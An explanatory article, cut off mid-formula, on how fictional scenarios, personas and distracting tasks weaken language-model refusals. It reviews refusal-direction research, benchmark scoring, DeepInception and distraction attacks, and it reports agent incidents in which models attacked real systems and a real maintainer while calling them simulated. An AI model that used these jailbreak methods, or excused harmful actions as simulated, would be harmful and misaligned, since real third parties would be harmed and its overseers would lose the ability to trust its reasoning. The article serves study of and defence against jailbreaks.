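# Virtual scenarios and distracting tasks as jailbreaks: why added load can weaken a language model's refusals

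## What refusals are, and what the two techniques do to them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Virtual scenarios and distracting tasks are jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences, whereas many others disguise the wording of the request, for instance with misspellings or ciphers, or append a string of characters found by computer search. A virtual scenario, also called "context virtualisation", places the harmful request in a fictional, simulated or role-play setting. A distracting task, also called "attention distraction", puts unrelated or demanding work before or around the request.

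Both techniques usually raise the load of a prompt, meaning the amount and difficulty of the work it contains besides the harmful request. Why this can weaken a refusal is an open question. The extra text may draw the model's attention away from the request. It may make the prompt a kind that safety training never covered. Or checking for harm may need some limited capacity that the other work has used up. Each of these explanations is a claim about how the model produces a refusal internally.

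### How a model comes to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue almost anything, including harmful material. They then fine-tune it into an assistant. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods for the safety part of this fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer; in a variant, another AI system compares the answers. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers without first learning a reward function to score them. Models trained in these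 ways often have what *HarmBench* calls "refusal mechanisms", meaning that they identify a request as harmful and decline it.

A refusal is text that the model has learned to write. The same weights that produce a recipe or a proof also produce "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", one token at a time, because training made those tokens the likely continuation of a harmful request. No separate program inspects the request first, so anything in the prompt that changes the model's computation can, in principle, change whether it refuses.

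Companies often put separate checks around a model, such as filters that scan its inputs and outputs. Mazeika and colleagues class these as system-level defences because they don't change the model itself. When such a filter blocks a message, that is not a refusal in the sense used here, although a user may not be able to tell the difference.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, which a series of layers updates in turn. Attention heads move information from one token to another. At each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and those before it, then brings in a mixture of their information in those proportions. If a harmful request sits among a thousand other tokens, each head divides its weight between the request and all those other tokens. The fraction that falls on the request is called the attention share.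 A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads that pick up different things, so a low share in one head doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the information in the request.

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and it may be many times longer than the prompt. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the attention heads spread their weight over it too, so by the time the answer begins, the trace is part of the context around the request.

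### The refusal direction

Much of what researchers know about refusal inside a model goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models of between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model read 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last few tokens before the answer starts. For a given layer and token position they then averaged. If μ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and ν the mean on the harmless ones, the candidate direction is

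r = μ − ν

which is the step that leads from a typical harmless activation to a typical harmful one. Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate. The researchers kept one per model, choosing on a separate set of instructions the candidate that best switched refusal off and on while disturbing little else.

To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted whatever part of x lies along it:

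x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. They did this at every layer and every token. To add the direction, they computed x′ = x + r at the layer from which r came.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, though a real model has thousands of dimensions. If the harmful mean is (5, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), then r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). Removal changes a harmful request's activation from (4.5, 3) to (0, 3), leaving the second number, which might encode the topic or the language, unchanged. Addition changes a harmless request's activation from (1, 2) to (5, 2), where the activations of harmful requests usually are.

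Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it increased refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B normally listed the health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the model's weights, and the edited models kept nearly all their other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9 before. The edit removed most of the refusal behavior, but not all of it. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% with it. Something besides the removed direction seems to have made the model refuse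 when the prompt was present.

Another experiment in the same work links refusal to attention. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests followed by a string of characters that suppresses refusal. The activations at the last token no longer pointed along the refusal direction and looked much like those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to that direction had shifted their attention from the request to the appended string. The refusal direction stayed strong when a random string of the same length was appended instead, so extra text alone, at least in that small amount, did not weaken the refusal signal. The researchers stress that the result comes from one suppressing string in one model, and that string was gibberish rather than a story or an arithmetic problem.

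Later work has kept the method but complicated the claim. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the direction in much the same way for two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. The difference matters because, as Arditi and colleagues concede, their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. They found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal remained while the refusal disappeared. If that holds generally, a jailbreak can succeed even when the model registers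 the harm.

It is also unclear whether a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals such as "I lack the ability to do that". Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The refusal direction therefore seems useful for measuring refusal, but a poor description of how refusal is structured inside the model.

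### How researchers count a success

Experiments on jailbreaks report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests in a test set that a judge counts as answered. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer amounts to harmful compliance. In symbols, for N attempts with answers a₁ to a_N,

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(aᵢ)

where c is 1 if the judge counts the answer as a success and 0 if not. Twelve successes in 50 attempts make 24%. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the judge into the very definition of the attacker's task, which is to find a prompt whose answer the judge marks as fulfilling the harmful goal. A success rate thus always describes an attack, a model and a judge together.

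Automated jailbreak judges vary widely in accuracy. Chao and colleagues tested six on 300 pairs of prompts and answers, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct verdict. A judge that searches for stock phrases of refusal matched the experts' verdict 56% of the time and wrongly flagged as jailbreaks 64.2% of the answers the experts had judged harmless. The best judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with written instructions, matched it 90.7% of the time. Llama Guard, a model built for safety classification, missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks.

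The test sets are lists of things a model should not do. HarmBench has 510 of these "behaviours", of which 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background passage that the request refers to, and 110 come with an image. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories of misuse. Slightly under half come from earlier sets, including HarmBench. JailbreakBench also pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic. One pair has a request to plan a fraudulent charity and a request to describe past cases of charity fraud. The harmless requests help identify models and defences that achieve safety by refusing everything on a sensitive subject.

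A jailbreak's success rate also needs a baseline, because some models answer some harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the rates with and without jailbreaks separately. An agent running on Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model, gave harmful help on 3.67% of plainly worded harmful requests. For an undefended agent in the same test framework, the rate averaged 34% across nine established jailbreaks. The two figures come from different sets of requests, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure the jailbreaks' effect, but it is wide enough to show that refusing plain requests doesn't ensure resistance to jailbreaks.

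Comparing numbers from different papers is even harder. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that papers reported success as raw jailbreak rates, likelihoods of compliance or loosely defined toxicity, with no way to convert one into another.

### Where the names come from

The term "virtualization" comes from computer security. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and the real hardware carries out whatever the simulated one executes. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. A prompt sets up a fictitious scenario, the model works out what would happen in it, and the resulting text is as real as any other. The paper also kept the notion of booting, since its version used several messages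 to establish the fiction before making the request.

Kang and colleagues tested 25 situations, five for each of five misuses. They counted an attempt as a success only if it got past OpenAI's input filter, its output filter and the model's own training. Virtualisation succeeded every time, but plain requests had already succeeded in all the scam and fake-product-promotion cases and in 60% of the phishing cases. The technique therefore raised the success rate only for hate speech, conspiracy theories and phishing. OpenAI later patched many of the prompts, though the researchers reported that modified versions still worked.

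"Pretending" and "attention shifting" date from the same year. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, gathered 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website and sorted them by hand. A pretending prompt changes the context of the conversation and keeps its intention: within a role-playing game, say, the user is still asking the forbidden question. Attention shifting changes both. The model receives some other job, such as continuing a text, translating one or tracing what a program would do, and the forbidden content comes out as a by-product. (Their remaining type, privilege escalation, claims special permissions for the user.)

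The "attention" in "attention shifting" has its everyday meaning. Liu and colleagues could not inspect ChatGPT's attention heads because the system was closed. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains this type of jailbreak without referring to attention heads, as a case where the model's tendency to continue text outweighs its training to refuse. Only five of the 78 prompts Liu and colleagues studied (6.41%) used attention shifting, and at least three of those must also have used pretending, which appeared in 76 prompts (97.44%).

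Two taxonomies from 2026 group jailbreaks differently from earlier work. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome sort jailbreaks into seven families, which they checked against a red-teaming exercise with students. One family, "impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios", includes both Kang's virtualisation and Liu's pretending. Another, "cognitive overload and attention misalignment", includes distracting instructions, requests recast as mathematics or split into pieces, and requests buried in very long prompts. The other five cover persuasion, claimed privileges, encoding, conflicting goals and poisoned data.

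Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sort attacks by the weakness they exploit. They trace two weaknesses to training: gaps in the data, and habits of human behaviour that the model has absorbed. Two more come from how a model runs. One is its dependence on what it has already written. The other is "attention dilution", which an attacker can cause through length or through content that competes for attention. About two thirds of the 43 attacks they classify fall at least partly under dilution, including ciphers and role-play. DeepInception, an attack built on a fictional scenario, is classified only under dilution.

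Names like "overload", "dilution" and the "task-overload" in Hong and colleagues need some caution because they sound like findings about what goes on in the model. In Zhou and colleagues, three researchers assigned the label by applying written definitions to published attacks, so it describes how an attack is supposed to work. Someone would still have to measure the attention weights to learn whether it does work that way. Calling the same prompts distracting tasks assumes nothing about the mechanism.

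### One request, wrapped two ways

The working distinction is simple. A scenario changes what the request appears to be, while a distracting task changes what surrounds it.

Suppose a model has been trained to refuse bread recipes, so it declines when asked how to bake a loaf. A virtual scenario would make the question part of a story, such as one where an old baker teaches an apprentice, and ask the model to write the lesson. The user now seems to want fiction, but the recipe in the dialogue would work just as well. A distracting task would leave the question undisguised but make it a small part of a prompt filled with other jobs, such as doing long additions, alphabetizing a list of towns, and shortening a paragraph.

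The two techniques help separate the effects of disguise and load. A virtual scenario can be one sentence long and add almost no work, so if it succeeds, overload is an unlikely reason. If the model answers a plainly worded request placed among hard arithmetic problems, misread intent explains little, because the request was not disguised.

Real attacks usually combine disguise with added load. An elaborate fiction with several characters and rules disguises the request and also gives the model more to keep track of. ReNeLLM, an attack that *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes, rewords the request and then embeds it in a task such as completing code or filling in a form, which changes both its wording and its context. Liu's text-continuation prompts are also mixed, because a story to continue is both a fiction and a task. We can't tell from a mixed attack's success rate whether the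 disguise or the load was responsible. To separate them, an experiment must vary the load while holding the wording of the request fixed, or vary the wording while holding the load fixed.

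## Placing a request inside a fictional or simulated scenario

When a user plainly asks the model from the earlier example, which was trained to refuse bread recipes, for a recipe, it answers as an assistant giving real advice, and the likely next sentence is a refusal. In a story about an old baker teaching his apprentice, the model writes the baker's words, and the lesson counts as fiction. The likely next sentence is then whatever an old baker would say, which in stories is rarely a refusal.

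A scenario can therefore change who is speaking, whether the output counts as real, or which continuation is most probable, but it need not change all three. The word "scenario" covers three kinds of setup. In the first, the user gives the model a role to play, with or without a plot. In the second, the request is placed inside a story, where the model remains the author and a character supplies the information. In the third, the user tells the model that it is in a test or a simulation, so its actions affect nobody. This third kind requires no fiction, because it is a claim about the model's real situation and is sometimes true.

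### Giving the model a role

Giving a model a role to play can make it refuse far less often. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused between 85% and 99% of the harmful requests in two test sets when the requests were sent alone, but between 1% and 3% when a persona prompt was added.

Refusals fall much less in some other models. *PersonaHate* (2026), a project that generates artificial hate speech as research data, compared 3,400 direct requests with 3,400 persona-based ones on each of three models. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 100% to 79.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100% to 87.7%. Both works count refusals rather than harmful answers. PersonaHate also detects refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", a method that did badly in JailbreakBench's comparison of judges. This method would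 miss a refusal phrased in a character's own words, so the true drop may be smaller.

A role can also make a model stricter. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) gave a model the role of a safety monitor, and the model's refusal rate on JailbreakBench rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. This persona adds text to read and a role to maintain, as do personas that weaken refusals, so what the character would do seems to matter more than the added load.

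*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) isolates the effect of the role better than a before-and-after comparison of refusal rates. The researchers wrote four role-play wrappers, put a harmful request and a matched harmless one into each, and compared these with the same requests without a wrapper. The harmless requests help show how a wrapper changes the model's activations when there is nothing to refuse. The analysis starts from harmful requests that the model refused without a wrapper, since only those refusals could be reversed. It then compares the cases where the wrapper reversed the refusal with those where the refusal held.

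In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), researchers added a "compliant persona" direction to a model's activations, much as Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction. A Llama model's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at a later layer brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. In this model, a shift of persona was therefore enough to suppress refusals without a story or extra task. However, steering is cruder than prompting, and a role described in a prompt may not shift the activations nearly as far.

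*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined what role-play prompts themselves add and found a persona direction whose cosine with the refusal direction was −0.30. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.) Role-play pushed slightly against refusal, but its effect was mostly unrelated to refusal. On Falcon-Mamba, strengthening refusal alone left the attack success rate at 38.0%, suppressing the persona alone left it at 79.5%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. The combination had less effect on Mistral-7B, where it lowered the rate from 86.0% to 51.0%.

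Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads, so a loss of attention share can't explain why role-play jailbreaks work on it. The researchers also observed that a defence could make the model begin with a refusal, but the persona was still in the context and pulled the text back towards the harmful answer.

### DeepInception and the nested story

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known story-based attack, DeepInception, as a way to "hypnotize" a model. The attacker asks for a story whose characters create their own stories, several layers deep, and every layer involves the forbidden subject. The attack requires no access to the model's weights and no search for effective wording.

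Li and colleagues took the idea from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. An experimenter told participants acting as teachers to punish a learner's mistakes with increasingly strong electric shocks, and 65% were willing to give shocks that might be dangerous. In the analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the model is the teacher, and the story's content is the learner. The model is supposed to gradually enter a state of "self-loss" in which it follows instructions without considering the harm.

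The paper also states the idea in probabilities. Let X be the harmful request and H the harmful answer. Safety training keeps p(H | X) small. The attacker adds a scenario X′, and the model writes some story text H′ along with the answer. Then

p(H, H′ | X, X′) = p(H | H′, X, X′) × p(H′ | X, X′)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bread model gives a recipe 1% of the time when asked plainly. When asked for a story about a baker, it starts one 90% of the time, and half of those stories go on to include the recipe. Asking for the story therefore produces the recipe 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time.

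The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any text at all, so it can't show that the attack works or why. It does locate the question, which is why H should become likely once H′ is on the page. Li and colleagues checked that it does, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | everything before it))

for a text of n tokens. They took harmful answers obtained from one model, Vicuna, and placed them after the text that different techniques had drawn from Llama-2. The answers were less surprising after a nested story than after a persuasion attack or a plain request. So the first factor does rise. Their explanation for the rise is Milgram, which the measurement doesn't test.

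The main experiments used requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions from which the researchers removed near-repeats. The percentages in the paper look like attack success rates and aren't. A GPT-4 judge scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the paper reports the average as a percentage of 5. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 20%. GPT-4's 41.6% is an average of 2.08, which means that at most 27% of its answers can have received the top score. (A few entries for a rival attack are 0.0%, which the scale can't produce, so the figures need some care.)

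| Model | Nested story, AdvBench | Five plain requests later | Nested story, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 69.6% | 73.4% | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 71.2% | 45.0% | – |
| Llama-2 7B | 42.8% | 28.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 31.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 28.3% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | – | 22.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | – | – | 21.6% |
| Llama-3 70B | – | – | 22.8% |

Li and colleagues also varied the parts of the prompt. Increasing the number of layers from one to five raised the scores, and adding characters sometimes did too. On Llama-2, combining a scene with several layers worked better than using either alone. Too many layers weakened the attack because the model's responses sometimes no longer addressed the harmful goal.

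The effect of adding layers may not come from load alone, because each layer also moves the request further from a plain question. The researchers credit both the added complexity and the better concealment. The full version also asks for more specific output than the stripped-down versions, which could by itself raise a harmfulness score. None of these comparisons changes the amount of work while keeping the disguise fixed.

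The original prompt looks weak on later models, but at least part of the drop comes from a change of test set. On JailbreakBench, it scored barely above 20% against Llama-3 and GPT-4o, but also against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it had scored far higher against those two older models on AdvBench. An automated version that keeps asking follow-up questions did better, scoring 57.4% against GPT-4o and about 31% to 35% against the Llama-3 models. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, the paper reports one successful example but no success rate.

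Developers have also had years to train against DeepInception's prompt, which was published in 2023, so its fixed wording is best treated as history. Even at the time, a short reminder to behave responsibly lowered its success rate to between 20.0% and 21.6% on Llama-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though the rate on GPT-3.5 rose slightly. Other fictional-scenario prompts are still in use, and Mia and colleagues list role-playing among the basic jailbreaking techniques in their 2026 review.

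### Hypnosis or just storytelling?

A simpler explanation than hypnosis for why DeepInception works is that the model continues the story. Li and colleagues suggest something similar in an appendix, where they write that the model may treat a crime in a story as part of the plot and follow the storyline. The hypnosis analogy adds to this explanation only if it predicts something that the simpler one does not.

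A hypnotised model should keep complying after the story ends because its state has changed, whereas a model that was only telling a story should go back to refusing. Li and colleagues tested almost exactly this. After a nested story, they sent new harmful requests from the same set, plainly worded and without any scene. Scores fell by 13 to 26 points on four of the five models. The researchers describe the follow-up answers as more harmful than the first ones, but that was true only of Falcon.

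The scores didn't fall all the way to 20%, so some of the effect carried over. Hypnosis isn't needed to explain this either, because the earlier exchange was still in the context, and a model is more likely to comply in a conversation where it has already complied. In a separate test, where the follow-up questions stayed within the scene, GPT-4's score rose from 24.0% to 53.0% over three questions. Both explanations would predict that rise.

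If harmful text lulls a model into a relaxed state, as the comparison with hypnosis suggests, then reading it should have some effect whatever the model is asked to do with it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a related case by varying whether the examples in a prompt were harmful or safe, and whether the instructions were neutral or told the model to imitate the examples. Harmful examples had little effect unless the model was told to imitate them. With harmful financial advice, none of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned under neutral instructions, compared with 66.4% under the instruction to imitate. The figures were 1.6% and 53.9% for sports, and 0.8% and 32.8% for false beliefs. Safe examples had no such effect under either instruction. The researchers note that ordinary instruction-following predicts the same pattern, which is another reason not to explain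 it as hypnosis.

Analogies with human psychology have a more general problem because the models' training data includes psychology research. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for the classic framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. When the prompt didn't name the effect, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both descriptions. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. The researchers can't tell whether the model was applying what it had learned about the effect or reacting to signs of a test. Either way, a model that behaves like Milgram's participants may only be reproducing descriptions of them from its training data.

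So the hypnosis analogy explains no result that other accounts can't also explain. The storytelling account is better supported, but it explains fairly little, because every output of a language model is a continuation, including refusals. It doesn't explain why safety training made refusal the likely continuation of a plain request but not of a request inside a story. One possible answer is mismatched generalisation, meaning that the training may not have covered such stories.

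### Telling the model that nothing is real

A claim of simulation works differently from a story, because it gives a reason to think that no harm will follow. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The models had to decide whether a claim about their situation made a harmful action acceptable, though these cases were not jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to get around a refusal.

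Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. In one exercise, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic at first attributed the behaviour largely to the models' false belief, which it called arguably reasonable.

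Anthropic's second analysis, in September 2026, weakened that explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence the model saw. Showing it signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the PyPI plan, raised the share of runs in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs regardless. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of runs.

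The UK AI Security Institute found the same split in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked the real maintainer of a public code repository while calling him simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25.

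The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository held a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer might have such a file too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favored the conclusion that the scenario was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that the motive is hard to establish.

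Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, sometimes justified attacks on outside targets by saying that the targets were simulated. They were, and the model found some real flaws in the simulation, but it also called one string fake because it supposedly had 63 characters, when it had 64. It is still unclear whether the belief that the targets were simulated led to some of the attacks or the model used it to justify something it was going to do anyway.

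If a model's reasoning trace describes a request as only fiction, that is weak evidence that the fiction caused the model to comply. To test this, researchers have to change the fictional frame and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

Suspecting a test is also different from believing that nobody in a scenario is real. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) kept or cut sentences in Qwen 3 32B's reasoning trace where the model remarked that it might be in a test. In one comparison, keeping a remark about a capability test raised refusals by 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance, and keeping one about a safety test raised them by 3.9. The researchers warn that their groups of runs may differ in other ways. Still, suspecting a test did not make the model more compliant. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise found that newer Claude models, which more often suspected a test of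 their alignment, attacked less. The team can't say how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

An agent doesn't always have to decide whether its world is real. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat and faced a claim that the people on the roster were not real. One agent rejected the claim because the plant's physical readings were consistent with one another. Another refused to treat the question as relevant to its duty. The second response seems more robust because it doesn't depend on evidence that an attacker may control.

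### Why a rule against fiction fails

Training a model to refuse stories and role-play because they can carry harmful requests would also block legitimate ones, such as those from novelists writing about murderers, teachers asking students to argue as historical villains, and security trainers staging break-ins so that staff can learn to spot them. Li and colleagues tried a defence that shows the model examples of good behaviour before the user's request. It blocked many attacks, but it also made models decline ordinary requests for stories. A model trained to refuse one kind of frame would still be vulnerable to the same harmful request in another.

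Harmful information remains usable when a fictional character speaks it, so a model can't allow everything in fiction. The model has to judge whether the content would be harmful if someone took it out of the story. A thriller's poisoner has to be frightening and plausible, but that hardly ever requires quantities that would work.

Models can already distinguish a request for usable harmful content from a request to explain the same topic, at least when the request is plain. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote 265 requests of the first kind as requests of the second. They tried each rewrite four times, and 263 of the 265 got an answer every time. Since the topic was the same, refusals of the original requests must have depended on what the user could do with the answer.

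Changing the frame of a request can change the content of the answers as well as the refusal rate, which makes a fall in refusals hard to interpret. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether models would write fallacious arguments, such as attacks on an opponent's character. Under an educational frame, refusals fell sharply in Claude and GPT models, but the answers also shifted towards fallacies labelled as fallacies, as a teacher would want. The frames differed in role, format, stated purpose and whether they named a target, so the result can't be attributed to the word "lesson" alone.

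Automated checkers also have difficulty judging content apart from its story. OpenAI's content detector passed all the answers that DeepInception drew from GPT-4, and Llama Guard passed 96.9% of them. Li and colleagues take this to mean that fiction also hides harmful content from the detectors. It could equally mean that much of the text was harmless outside the story, and that the GPT-4 judge had been scoring how villainous the characters were. To decide between these explanations, someone with the relevant expertise would have to read the answers and assess what they could be used for.

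Even this test fails for some requests. A realistic phishing email written for a training course would work just as well on a real victim, and PersonaHate's artificial hate speech is hateful wherever it appears. Legitimate and malicious users would receive the same content, so the difference lies in who is asking and what they will do with it. The model usually has only the user's account of this, and an attacker can give the same account.

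## Surrounding a request with other tasks

Unlike a story or a role, a distracting task gives the model no reason to think a harmful request is innocent. If the bread model explains how to bake a loaf once the question is placed among ten long additions and a list of towns to alphabetise, the extra tasks seem to be responsible.

Prompts in published attacks usually combine extra work with a disguised request and an instruction to concentrate on one part of the prompt, and only the extra work is load in the ordinary sense.

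### Work, disguise and orders to concentrate

Extra work is any task unrelated to the request, like the additions. Disguise changes the request itself so that its meaning is harder to see. The user might put the question about the loaf into a simple cipher, or ask about heating a mixture of flour and water. An order to concentrate directs the model to focus on one part of the prompt, such as by skipping the towns and answering the baking question in full.

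Telling the model to concentrate on one task removes some of the extra work. If an attack succeeds only when it includes such an instruction, overload is probably not why the model fails to refuse. Disguising a request adds work, because the model has to decode the request before answering it. When a model answers a request in cipher, decoding may have used up effort needed to check for harm. But the model may also have failed to recognise the harm, or its safety training may never have covered requests in cipher.

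None of the experiments below varies only the load while keeping the request in plain words and allowing the same number of attempts in every condition.

### Two early attacks

*Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper applying the idea of overload to jailbreaks. It tested three kinds of prompt: those that mixed languages, those that replaced explicit wording with veiled expressions, and those that made the model reason from an effect back to its cause. The paper reported that these prompts jailbroke every model studied and that existing defences hardly helped.

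All three kinds change the request or how the model has to approach it, but none surrounds it with unrelated tasks. Any extra effort therefore goes into working out what the user wants. These methods disguise the request more than they distract the model, so their success can't show whether adding ten long, unrelated tasks would have the same effect.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues came closer to testing distraction in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (2024). They started from an earlier finding that irrelevant text makes language models worse at mathematical reasoning. They had one model write prompts that set a complicated main task and placed the harmful request inside it as a side task. They excluded role-play because other researchers had already shown that it worked, although a main task could still use a story, such as the Trojan Horse.

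When the request was buried as a side task, the model often blended its answer into the main task and produced something unrealistic or meaningless. The prompts therefore also told the model to drop the main task and concentrate on the side task, and to begin its answer by saying it would do so. Xiao and colleagues call this "memory reframing", and it relies on models' tendency to continue from what they have just written.

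The researchers tested the prompts on 50 requests that Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all refused when asked plainly. The best single prompt succeeded 70.0% of the time against Llama-2, 66.7% against GPT-3.5 and 38.0% against GPT-4. To see which parts mattered, they removed either the concealment or the order to concentrate from the guidelines given to the prompt-writing model. The rates in this comparison are all lower because the prompt-writing model had no examples.

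| Version of the attack | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34% | 34% |
| Without concealment in a complex task | 2% | 34% |
| Without the order to concentrate | 36% | 8% |

The attack depended on different parts for each model. Removing concealment cut successes on Llama-2 from 17 to one but did not affect GPT-3.5. Removing the order to concentrate cut successes on GPT-3.5 from 17 to four, while Llama-2 answered one more request.

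The GPT-3.5 result is hard to explain by load. The attack's success rate did not fall when the researchers stopped asking for a complicated main task, but it fell by more than half when they stopped telling the model to ignore that task. The weakened version still told the model to begin by agreeing to help, so that instruction alone was not enough to keep the success rate high.

The Llama-2 result fits the load explanation better, but it fits the disguise explanation equally well, because the guideline the researchers removed both added a complicated task and hid the request inside it. The prompt-writing model also wrote new prompts for each version, so the versions may differ in more than the missing part.

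Two further results suggest that making a prompt longer or harder doesn't reliably help the attacker. When the researchers added examples of a model declining harmful requests, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 66.7% to 6.0%, even though they had searched for new prompts against the defended model. The examples made the prompt longer, but their content evidently mattered more. Morse code also adds work, but a model can't answer a request it can't decode, and encoding the request this way cut the success rate to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 and to zero on Llama-2.

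### Ordinary questions under load

In *Cognitive Overload Attack*, Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024) tried to connect jailbreaks with load more systematically. They took their framework from cognitive load theory, which describes how the limits of human working memory affect learning. They had models do tasks such as arithmetic and rewriting text before answering a question, and combined these tasks to create six levels of load. The model had to write out the result of every task first, so much of the load came from its own text.

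The researchers measured load partly by counting the tokens that the model wrote before reaching the question. The count rose significantly as they added jobs, but this was almost inevitable because each job gave the model more to write. The increase therefore doesn't show that any capacity inside the model was being used up.

Half of the study used harmless questions. In a preliminary test, Llama-3 70B answered 100 questions about science experiments, and each kind of added task lowered the average quality of its answers, even when used alone. The researchers then asked six models to write programs that draw an owl or a unicorn. As the load grew, the drawings became less recognisable, and some programs had errors or used the wrong software package.

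For the main test, they took 100 ordinary questions from a standard benchmark and disguised each one so that the model had to decode it. Three judge models compared the answers given under each load with the answer given under no load. The researchers then ran a paired t-test on the scores before and after each increase in load. For n pairs whose differences have mean d̄ and standard deviation s, the test computes

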